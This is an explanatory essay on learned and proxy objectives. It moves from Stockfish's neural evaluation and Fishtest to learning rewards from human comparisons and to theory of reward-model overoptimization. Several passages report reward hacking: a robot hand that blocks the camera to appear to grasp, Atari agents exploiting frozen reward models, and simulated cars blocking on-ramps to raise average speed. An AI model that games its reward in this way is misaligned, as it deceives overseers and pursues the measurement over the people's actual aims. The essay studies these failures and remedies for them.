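The network that replaced Stockfish's evaluation function came from shogi, or Japanese chess. Yu Nasu designed it in 2018 to run on an ordinary processor and called it NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Its usual inputs in shogi, which early Stockfish networks also used, record where each piece stands relative to the player's own king. Chess has 64 king squares, 64 piece squares and 10 kinds of piece other than kings, which gives 64 × 64 × 10 = 40,960 inputs for each side. At most 30 of these are active at once.

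The network's first layer adds up a list of numbers for each input that is on. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the list for its old square and adds the list for its new one, instead of calculating the whole sum again. Even so, the network takes longer to run than the old evaluation function. According to Stockfish's documentation, which a Lichess user reposted in *SF wiki exploration*, the program typically searches about half as many positions per second with the network.

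The network's more accurate evaluation more than made up for the lost speed. *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the Stockfish project's post of August 2020, reports 60,000 fast games between the network and the hand-designed evaluation. The network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, a score of 63 per cent, or a gain of 92.8 Elo. In 40,000 longer games on eight processor threads, the gain was 89.5 Elo. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was stronger than version 11 by an estimated 130 Elo, according to Doggers's Chess.com article *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The release also included related tuning of the rest of the program.

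Version 12 combined the network with the old hand-designed function. A developer's note in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020) explains the idea of using the network only where material was fairly balanced. The developers kept the old function for positions where one side was already far ahead, because it was quicker and its errors mattered less there. They also hoped that its code might supply useful inputs to the network or the search.

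That hope was not fulfilled, and in July 2023 the developers deleted the hand-designed evaluation. In a note copied in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, they wrote that it was probably the best of its class but had become unimportant to the program's strength, while making up about a quarter of the code. Removing it lowered the program's rating by between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo in three tests of 100,000 games each. By then, according to the documentation, the hand-designed evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, a much larger gap than in 2020.

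Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the hand-designed evaluation function, and it used a second, smaller network to score nearly decided positions. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, uses a single network and gains up to 44 Elo over version 18. As with TD-Gammon, people no longer set the weights but still use their knowledge of the game to choose some of the inputs. Version 18 added inputs for which pieces are under threat, and version 19 removed the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns.

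### What the network learned from

The first chess networks of this type learned partly by copying the hand-designed evaluation they would replace. *Stockfish NN release (NNUE)* (Desevac, 2020) reposts instructions published in May 2020 by Hisayori Noda, who brought the design to Stockfish. The program first played games using its hand-designed evaluation and recorded 10 million positions, each with a score from a search eight half-moves deep. A network with random initial weights then learned to predict those scores. In the next round, the program used the network as its evaluation to generate new training positions.

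A network trained to imitate the old evaluation function could outplay it because the training targets came from a search. The old function might score a position as level when a search eight half-moves deep found that one side was about to lose a bishop. A network that learned to predict the search's score could detect some of these problems without searching. The program then searched ahead using this more accurate evaluation, much as Samuel's program had done with its revised weights.

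Search scores are also not the only possible target. The training guide for Stockfish NNUE, an early experimental version, describes a setting, λ, that mixes them with the results of the games. (It is unrelated to the λ in TD-Gammon.) In simplified form, the network learns to predict

λ·p + (1 − λ)·z

where p is the search score converted into an expected result between 0 and 1, and z is the actual result, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Suppose the search gives a player an expected result of 0.70 but the player goes on to lose. At λ = 1 the target is 0.70, at λ = 0.5, the setting in Noda's instructions, it is 0.35, and at λ = 0 it is 0.

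A single game result is a noisy guide to how good a position was, because a player may reach a good position and then blunder thirty moves later. A search score is less noisy, but it repeats any systematic mistake in the evaluation behind it. In the forum discussion *NNUE — Newbie Questions*, jdart and Witek (2022) compared settings of λ, the weight given to search scores. jdart, who writes the chess program Arasan, used 0.75 for it and believed that recent versions of Stockfish used 1.0, which means search scores alone. This was an outsider's impression, and the setting has varied between training runs.

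The source of the scores also changed. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (June 2021) announced that Stockfish was using a network trained on Leela's data. According to the Stockfish 14 announcement, developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. For version 18, they could draw on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For version 19, they used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish's network now learns mainly to imitate a larger network that learned from games against itself, so its link to actual wins and losses is indirect.

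People still have to choose which positions to use as training data. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) recommends quiet ones and warns that positions with pending captures, forks or other tactical threats lead to a poor network. This is Shannon's rule applied to the training data. The network can't search, so positions whose scores depend on the next few moves are hard to learn from.

### Fishtest

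None of these training targets is the same as winning, and a network can predict them better while playing worse. In *Pytorch NNUE training*, gladius reported an example from the early development of Stockfish's current training software. gladius converted the best existing Stockfish network to the new software's format and measured its prediction error. At one setting of the scale, that network had a larger error than a weaker one. gladius concluded that the error was correlated with Elo but not representative of it.

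Stockfish's developers therefore judge a network by its games. Since 2013 they have used Fishtest, a system in which volunteers lend computers to play a proposed version against the current one. It has run more than 10 billion games. Fishtest doesn't fix the number of games in advance. As results come in, it calculates how much more probable they would be if the change were a real improvement of a stated size than if it were worth nothing. When the odds reach about 19 to 1 in either direction, the test stops and the change passes or fails. (The notes give the logarithm of the odds, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94.)

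A new Stockfish network that passed testing in May 2026 won 8,549 and lost 8,231 of the 32,000 games in its first test, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0642* (2026). That is a score of 50.5 per cent, or a gain of about 3.5 Elo. The network then had to pass a second test with longer games. Nobody could notice such a small improvement by looking at the network or watching it play, but Stockfish's strength comes from many such changes added together.

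Hand-written changes go through the same tests. Much of the search consists of hand-designed rules for deciding which lines to cut short and which to follow further. One old rule, the null move, gives the opponent two turns in a row and abandons the line if the program still has a good position. It can fail badly when every available move would damage a player's position, so programmers add exceptions. Version 18 refined a method called correction history, which adjusts the network's scores using patterns found earlier in the search. Programmers don't have to prove that a rule of this kind is sound, as long as the program wins more often with it.

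The distinction between hand-designed and learned evaluation is not always clear. In July 2023 the developer Linmiao Xu reintroduced multipliers that scale the network's output according to the number of pawns, a change recorded in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20230715-0716* (2023). A person chose the form of the adjustment, and an automatic method set four of its parameters by varying them and playing games. The old evaluation function had also benefited from Fishtest. Stockfish gained 120 Elo in Fishtest's first year, when everything in the program was hand-designed.

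The developers do not base every decision on Fishtest results alone. In 2023 they accepted a loss of about 2 Elo for simpler code. In May 2026 they removed the second, smaller network, although NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) lists two failed tests for the change. In one of them, the version without the small network lost 579 more games than it won out of 386,998, a difference of about half an Elo point. Describing version 19 as a whole, the project said that retiring the small network had improved play in positions that the engine used to misjudge.

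Both kinds of proxy worked in chess as long as developers selected them by results. Stockfish was already much stronger than human players with a hand-designed evaluation. The learned evaluation proved much better once developers had a network that ran fast enough on ordinary processors, but hand-designed search rules still help the program win.

### What chess made easy

This method needs a result that people can recognise and check many times. In chess, checking who has won takes almost no computation. In the 60,000-game test of 2020, each side had ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, so a 60-move game took at most 32 seconds. At that rate, the whole test would have taken one processor core about 22 days, but 10,000 cores could finish it in a little over three minutes. The Stockfish project reported that Fishtest had tens of thousands of cores by the release of Stockfish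 16. By contrast, a company that surveys its users after six months has to wait six months for each result.

The rules of chess also stay the same between tests, so an improvement measured this year is still valid next year. Even game programs can fail outside such stable conditions. For example, people have beaten strong Go programs with unusual play.

Fishtest's measure differs slightly from what users want. It compares Stockfish mainly with earlier versions of itself, and mostly in games much faster than the analysis many people use it for. The length of the games can affect which version does better. A network adopted in August 2026 was a little slower than the one before, and its developer wrote in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) that the new network's better evaluation wins out at very long time controls. The developers can deal with this by testing with longer games,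 since they still know what counts as a win.

In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, amchess (2023) objected to removing the old evaluation function, accepting a pure network "if the goal is just to increase elo" but arguing that the project was neglecting players who use such programs to improve their own chess. A hand-designed function scores ideas that a player can name, such as king safety or an isolated pawn, while a network trained to predict results can do so without keeping those ideas separate. Longer tests can't settle this objection, because whether a score helps someone learn depends on the learner, and the rules of chess don't define success at learning as they define a win.

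## How is an objective learned from human judgement?

Many tasks have no rule that defines success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The robot's reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear which readings indicate a good scrambled egg. But most people could say which of two attempts looks better.

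Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce the right behaviour. For example, someone who can't do a backflip can still recognise one. The assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, since anyone who can tell whether "yes" is correct already knows the answer. It holds if the system also has to explain its answer, because checking an explanation is usually easier than finding one. The judge only has to say which result is better, and reinforcement learning works out which actions led to it, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

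### Learning from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues' method repeats four steps:

1. The policy, which starts by acting at random, tries the task, and the program cuts short clips from the recording, each one to two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they are impossible to compare. The program discards pairs of the last kind.
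3. The program fits a reward model, which gives each moment a number, so that the clips people prefer tend to have higher totals.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can, and the new behaviour supplies new clips.

The third step needs a formula that links rewards to choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips, the model assumes that

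P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

If the predicted rewards for two clips total 3 and 1, the model gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88 per cent, that the person will pick the first. The loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Here the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13, if the person picks the first clip, and −ln 0.12, or about 2.1, if they pick the second. Training reduces the sum of these losses, so a surprising choice changes the network more than an expected one. The probability formula is the Elo formula for chess on a different scale, with a lead of 2 in predicted reward corresponding to about 347 Elo points.

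People sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better. The program therefore treats one answer in ten as random, which lowers the 88 per cent to 84 and keeps every prediction between 5 and 95 per cent. Without this allowance, a single wrong answer on an easy pair could produce a very large loss.

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of scores because the comparisons were more consistent. They also trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

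### Results on robots, Atari games and a backflip

The experimenters tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the learner. They compared training on human choices, on choices made by a program that added up the true reward in each clip, and on the true reward itself.

In eight simulated robot tasks, training on a reward learned from 700 comparisons came close to training on the true reward, though it was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons made by a program, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one. Human comparisons were usually a little less useful than the program's. They were more useful for a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less. The human results come from one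 run per task, and one of the researchers did the judging in two tasks, so small differences are weak evidence.

The seven Atari games were harder. Training on 5,500 human comparisons per game generally worked about as well as training on the program's choices, or slightly worse. In *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, training on the learned reward produced worse play than training on the game's own score, even when the program made the choices. In *Qbert*, the learner trained on human choices failed to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

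In the racing game *Enduro*, training on the learned reward worked better than training on the game's score. An untrained agent rarely overtakes another car by accident, so the score gives it little to learn from, but the human judges tended to favour any progress towards overtaking. A different learning method did about as well using the score alone, so the human judgements helped because the first learner explored poorly, as the shaping rewards helped the limited learners described earlier.

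The backflip is a better example of what the method is for, because the task had no built-in reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated practice. For comparison, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team spent two hours writing a reward by hand. In simplified form it was

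backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

The robot trained on this formula also did a backflip, but the team thought it was much less elegant. This was only one comparison, and the people who invented the method judged it by eye. Still, it shows that an hour of watching could replace two hours of choosing terms and weights.

The same announcement describes a failure in which a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges could not see depth in the picture, so their choices rewarded this behaviour. Adding thick white lines to the scene helped them judge distance and solved this particular problem.

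### Inferring a reward from behaviour

When people can do a task themselves, a designer can try to infer the reward from what they do. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds good behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In the version given in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), a person in state s takes action a with probability

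e^(β·Q(s,a)) / Σ e^(β·Q(s,b))

The sum is over all available actions b, and Q is the total future reward after an action, as in Q-learning. β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. If β = 1 and the two available actions have Q values of 3 and 1, the person takes the better one 88 per cent of the time. At β = 0 the choice is random. The method searches for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable.

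Many rewards fit the same behaviour equally well. If the person always acts optimally, even a reward of 0 everywhere fits, because it makes every action equally good. Allowing for mistakes rules out that reward when the behaviour is clearly not random, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. Potential-based shaping shifts Q equally for every action in a state, which multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number and leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. A cyclist who cares only about arriving and one who also gains 3 for each place forward and loses 3 for each place back would ride identically, so an observer could not tell them apart in that setting.

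As with Alice's vegetables, a new situation is needed to tell the rival explanations apart. The method in the 2026 paper therefore selects several environments, and the feedback to collect in each, so that together they rule out more candidate rewards. Demonstrations can also be impractical, because a person may be unable to show a robot with a very different body how to move.

Comparing clips can in principle distinguish the two cyclists. For the one who cares only about arriving, a clip of riding forward and a clip of riding back have the same total reward, while for the other the forward clip has more. But a person's choice between the clips shows which reward is right only if the person judges each clip solely by the reward inside it.

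### How means become ends

People also tend to look ahead. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving game that gives −1 for each move, 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose a car starts five moves from the goal. In one clip it drives two moves farther from the goal and collects a coin, and in the other it drives two moves closer.

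| | Away from the goal, with a coin | Towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inside the clip | −1 | −2 |
| Best possible reward afterwards | 43 | 47 |
| Total | 42 | 45 |

The 2017 formula counts only the first row and predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer the clip with the coin. A formula that uses the totals predicts that 95 per cent will prefer the second clip. If people choose the second clip, the 2017 method can fit that choice only by assigning extra reward to places near the goal, although the game gives none there.

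Theorem 2 of Marklund and colleagues shows how far this can go. A person compares two single steps that start in the same state and lead to different states, s′ and s″, and prefers the more promising one according to the logistic formula. The probability of choosing s′ then depends on V(s′) − V(s″), but the fitting method attributes the choice to a difference in reward, r̂(s′) − r̂(s″). With unlimited data the two differences must be equal. If such comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain, then in every state

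r̂(s) = V(s) + constant

The method has learned the value function and treats it as a reward. Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state environment described earlier, with a goal reward of 20 and a 1-in-15 chance of leaving the common state. A bonus of 1 in the intermediate state did no harm there, but the fitted reward does. With the common state set to 0, the fitted reward is about 16.8 in the intermediate state and 18.9 at the goal. Staying in the intermediate state therefore earns 16.8 per step, while continuing to the goal and starting again averages only 2.1. The theorem shows that the learner gets stuck in the intermediate state for any chance ε between 0 and 1 if the goal reward exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.08 here.

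Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, so real reward models should be less extreme than the one in Theorem 2. The clearest case in practice comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), whose method combined comparisons with recordings of an expert player and beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues report that a trained program climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. The reward model rewarded the program for every step it spent at the top, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

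Human foresight may not have caused this failure. In most of the experiments, a program made the choices using the game score, and Ibarz and colleagues attribute some exploits to reward models that got the timing of rewards slightly wrong. A 1.7-second clip that ends with a reward also includes the moments before it, and a single choice doesn't show which moment mattered. Human foresight may not explain the 2017 robot results either. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward worked better than the true one because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before high reward. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) take this result as a sign that people choose by expected future reward, but the 1,400 choices behind it came from a program that counted only the reward in the clip.

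In the Atari study, Ibarz and colleagues told the human judges to consider only what happened in the clip, but the judges preferred clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created "reward pits", the paper's term for situations where the program repeated useless behaviour. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the program sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

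### Changing the choice model

One remedy is to let the choice formula include expectations about the future. Marklund and Van Roy score a clip as

r(s₀,a₀) + … + r(s_T−1,a_T−1) + V(s_T)

and fit the reward r and the value V together. The two can be separated because V counts only for the state in which the clip ends, while r counts for every step along the way. If a chess player prefers clips that end with the opponent's queen captured, V can account for the preference and r can still reward only winning. V doesn't have to be accurate, because it describes what the person expects. The designer then trains the policy on r alone.

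Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the same corner. One wrongly believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game, although they did not have to separate reward from value. Comparing clips that end in the same state reduces the number needed, because V then cancels out. The simulated people also chose exactly as the formula assumes, which real people may not do.

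In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) keep the 2017 fitting method but interpret the fitted function as an estimate of advantage instead of reward. The advantage of an action is A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In the driving game, a move towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and a move away from it, with no coin, has an advantage of −2. This interpretation holds if people prefer the clip with fewer and smaller mistakes. The program can then take the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state.

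Using an exact advantage as a reward by mistake would not change the best policy. In the driving game, the advantage equals r + V(s′) − V(s), which is potential-based shaping with the true value as the potential. Theorem 2 leads to a worse result because its fitted reward depends only on the state. Such a reward can be high in a promising state, but it can't be lower for the action of staying there.

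Knox and colleagues found that one kind of estimation error matters a great deal. Adding the same number to the estimate for every move changes no prediction about clips of equal length, so the data can't determine that number, but it can change behaviour. For example, driving forward and back again has a total advantage of −2. If the fitted function is too high by 1.5 per move, the total becomes +1, and a car trained to maximise it will drive back and forth without ever arriving. Including clips that continue past the end of the task, where the reward is known to be 0, brought the estimates closer to the right level in simulated tests but did not fully correct them.

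Knox and colleagues also interpret the scores used to train chatbots as advantages rather than rewards. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the immediate score of each reply, without adding later scores in the conversation. This is the correct way to use an advantage, but it would be an odd way to use a reward.

The advantage model assumes that people know the best way to do the task. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) assume instead that people judge how the behaviour they are shown would continue. Their method uses no reward model. It collects several judgements of the same pair and converts the share of votes directly into a difference in expected reward, so that 88 per cent of the votes means a difference of about 2. In simulated robot control and language-model training, it did better in most settings than three other methods that learn directly from preferences, and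 its lead grew as tasks became longer. The methods differ in several ways, so the tests don't show how much the choice model contributed.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change people's choices to fit the formula. Showing subjects each clip's total under a given formula brought their choices close to it. Designers can't do this in practice, because calculating the totals requires the reward they are trying to learn. Training people to follow a formula also worked well, but in a follow-up on a new task it had no effect for one of the formulas, possibly because the subjects were tired. Rewording the question takes the least effort, but it had a significant effect only for some formulas in some settings.

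### Feedback during training

These repairs make the first fit more accurate. People can also correct the reward model while the policy is learning to exploit it. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the *Pong* player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, producing extremely long rallies. The early clips came from a player that had barely begun training, so people had not had the chance to judge such rallies.

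Ibarz and colleagues tested this more directly. They took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new players on them from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. The method had worked much better in these games when judges kept comparing new clips throughout training, because they could mark down an exploit once it began to appear. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploits only with frozen models.

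Waiting for an exploit to appear is acceptable in a video game but not for a robot that might drive into a ditch. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes a way to find some exploits in advance. The method uses a model of the environment to generate imaginary clips, including some that the current reward model rates as highly as possible. If a clip shows bad behaviour, the user's rating corrects the reward model before that behaviour occurs in the real environment. In a simple navigation task, the resulting policy avoided a trap that it had never visited. The tests used simulated users, and the method needs an environment model that can generate realistic clips, which is difficult to build for complicated visual scenes.

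## How hard can an imperfect objective be optimised before results get worse?

Leike and Reddy's method finds some of a reward model's errors before the system acts on them, but others will remain, and hand-written formulas have errors too. How much harm these errors do depends on how hard the system optimises the proxy, so a score that works well for choosing among ten options can fail badly for choosing among a million.

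### Random errors

Suppose a program writes several summaries of an article and a reward model picks the one to publish. The true quality of the summaries follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. If the program writes 100 summaries, the highest score is about 3.5 on average, but the winner's true quality is only about 1.8 on average, and the other half of its score is error.

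The general formula appears in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). When quality and error are independent and normal, and both average 0,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the variance of the error is three times that of the quality, only a quarter of the score reflects quality.

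In this case, searching harder never makes the result worse. With 10,000 summaries, the highest score is about 5.4, and the summary with that score has a quality of about 2.7. The publisher gets a summary whose quality is lower than its score, but higher than it would get by choosing from 100 summaries.

Averaging the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) reduces random errors. With four models whose errors are independent, the variance of the error falls to a quarter, and the real share of the score rises from 50 to 80 per cent, but the computation quadruples. Errors that all the models share, perhaps because they learned from the same raters, don't average out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites several studies in which ensembles helped, including one by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, who state in their title that ensembles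 "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### When large errors are common

Under a normal distribution, very large errors almost never happen. Some other distributions have heavy tails, so extreme values are much more common. Suppose that the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number z with probability 1/z². One error in 100 is then above 10, and one in 10,000 is above 100. The results below are for a publisher that accepts only summaries above some minimum score.

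| Minimum score | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

A summary with a quality of 100 practically never occurs, so a score of 100 nearly always comes from a huge error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the minimum score eventually brings average quality back to where it was without selection.

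They also showed that the most common safeguard can fail. When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the policy it started with. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(x)·ln(P(x)/Q(x))

P(x) is the new policy's probability of giving response x, Q(x) is the starting policy's, and the sum is over all responses. If the two policies are identical, the KL divergence is 0.

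With the heavy-tailed error above, a policy could raise the share of responses whose error exceeds 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred. This would add about 20 to the average score, with a KL divergence of 0.08. If the policy instead raised the share with errors above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, the average score would again rise by about 20, with a divergence of 0.00015. In both cases the penalty is tiny and average quality hardly changes, because nearly all responses are the same as before.

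The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together. They also proved that if errors are independent of quality and have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true quality of the best policy grow without limit.

Two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, although one gave ambiguous results on random text. The researchers also searched for text that would fool the larger model. A policy that used the most successful text in 1 per cent of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. This is encouraging, but the favourable theorem requires errors to be independent of quality, and real errors probably are not. Designers can rule out the heavy-tailed failure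 by capping the reward, but then all responses above the cap receive the same reward.

### What the proxy leaves out

Many errors are systematic because designers often leave out what is hard to measure, even when people care about it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a content feed with four aims: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the squares of the four amounts cannot exceed 100. The designers use the sum of revenue and engagement as the proxy because those two are the easiest to measure.

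Suppose that the feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, that no amount can fall below 0, and that the optimiser treats the two measured aims equally.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

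At first, optimising the proxy improves the feed, because a small loss of diversity allows a large gain in revenue. After the second row, the loss of diversity outweighs each further gain in revenue. The final 0.14 of proxy gain reduces true utility by almost 2.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that in their model this happens with any fixed proxy that omits at least one aim, under certain conditions. More of each aim must be better, and limited resources must force trade-offs. Any change to the world, taken far enough, must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each further unit of something adds less utility or takes more resources. Some omitted aim must also be able to fall very low. If it can fall far enough, complete optimisation of the proxy pushes true utility below any given level. In the table, the floor at 0 limits how far true utility can fall.

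One remedy is to hold everything outside the proxy constant. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the system has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. The other remedy is to change the proxy regularly. In the example, the designers should start with revenue and engagement, since these are scarce and an extra unit of either uses little room. They should stop or choose new aims when all four reach 5.

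The proof that regular updates work depends on the system moving slowly compared with the people who supervise it, and not interfering with their ability to change its objective. The system must also be efficient, meaning that it reduces diversity only when doing so increases revenue or engagement. Without the efficiency assumption, the only strategy with no risk of loss is to switch the system off immediately, which gains nothing. People also have to notice when an unmeasured aim is getting worse, which may be difficult if they left it out of the objective because they couldn't measure it.

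### Proxies that never disagree with the true aim

Ideally, a simplified objective would always be safe to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, improving a policy by the proxy can never make it worse by the true reward.

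In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values the two rooms more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally but omits the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room.

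The result changes if the robot can choose at random. Suppose that one policy cleans the attic 60 per cent of the time and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy that omits the kitchen gives the first policy 0.6 and the second 0, but the owner values them at 0.6 and 1. Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this problem. If a set of policies includes every slight adjustment of some policy's probabilities, a proxy is unhackable on that set only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards values them all equally.

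Skalse and colleagues also proved that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixed a small gap in this proof by excluding a rare special case. It also extended the negative result to simulators. On large sets of policies, an imperfect simulator will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the reward is correct. The guarantee for finite sets does not apply to simulators.

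These theorems don't show how much harm a proxy will do, because any reversal counts, however slight, even one between policies that no training process would ever produce. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, but still conclude that learned rewards are perhaps better used as aids to training than as specifications for a system to maximise.

### Staying near familiar behaviour

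Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a less strict definition. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true aim in behaviour they already know. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. Their definition requires a proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions produced by a reference policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

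In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with many human drivers. When the experimenters trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, those cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Motorway traffic then moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp for long, so ordinary traffic would not have revealed this flaw in the proxy.

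A learned reward can fail in the same way even if its average error is very small. Suppose a reward model is exactly right in 999 of every 1,000 situations that the reference policy encounters, and scores the other one 10 points too high. Its average error is 0.01, so it would do very well on a test that used data from that policy. But optimisation favours whatever the model scores highly. If a new policy learns to stay in the overrated situation, the model's average error on that policy is 10.

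Laidlaw and colleagues proved a limit on the damage, with both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r)·[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved into unfamiliar situations. It is the ratio of new to old frequency for each combination of situation and action, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the old one.

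They therefore recommend penalising √χ² instead of the usual KL divergence, because √χ² grows much faster when a policy often enters situations that are rare under the reference policy. Suppose a policy spends a tenth of its time in situations where the reference policy spends one thousandth of its time. The KL divergence is then 0.37 and χ² is 9.8. If the reference policy spent one ten-thousandth of its time there, the KL divergence would rise only to 0.60, but χ² would rise to about 100.

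The usual penalty also compares only the actions that the optimised policy and the reference policy choose in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy by this measure, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues detect this drift by comparing how often each policy reaches each situation.

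The next table gives the true reward in four of their tests, where higher is better. The first three proxies were hand-designed and the fourth was a reward model.

| | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
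| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Optimising the proxy alone gave much worse results than the reference policy in every test. The KL and χ² penalties both prevented most of the damage, and χ² did better. For the language model, each response is a single action, so the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent and only the choice between KL and χ² mattered.

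These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the experimenters tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward, which a designer who has only the proxy can't do. The χ² penalty is also harder to compute and needs an extra network to estimate how the two policies' behaviour differs.

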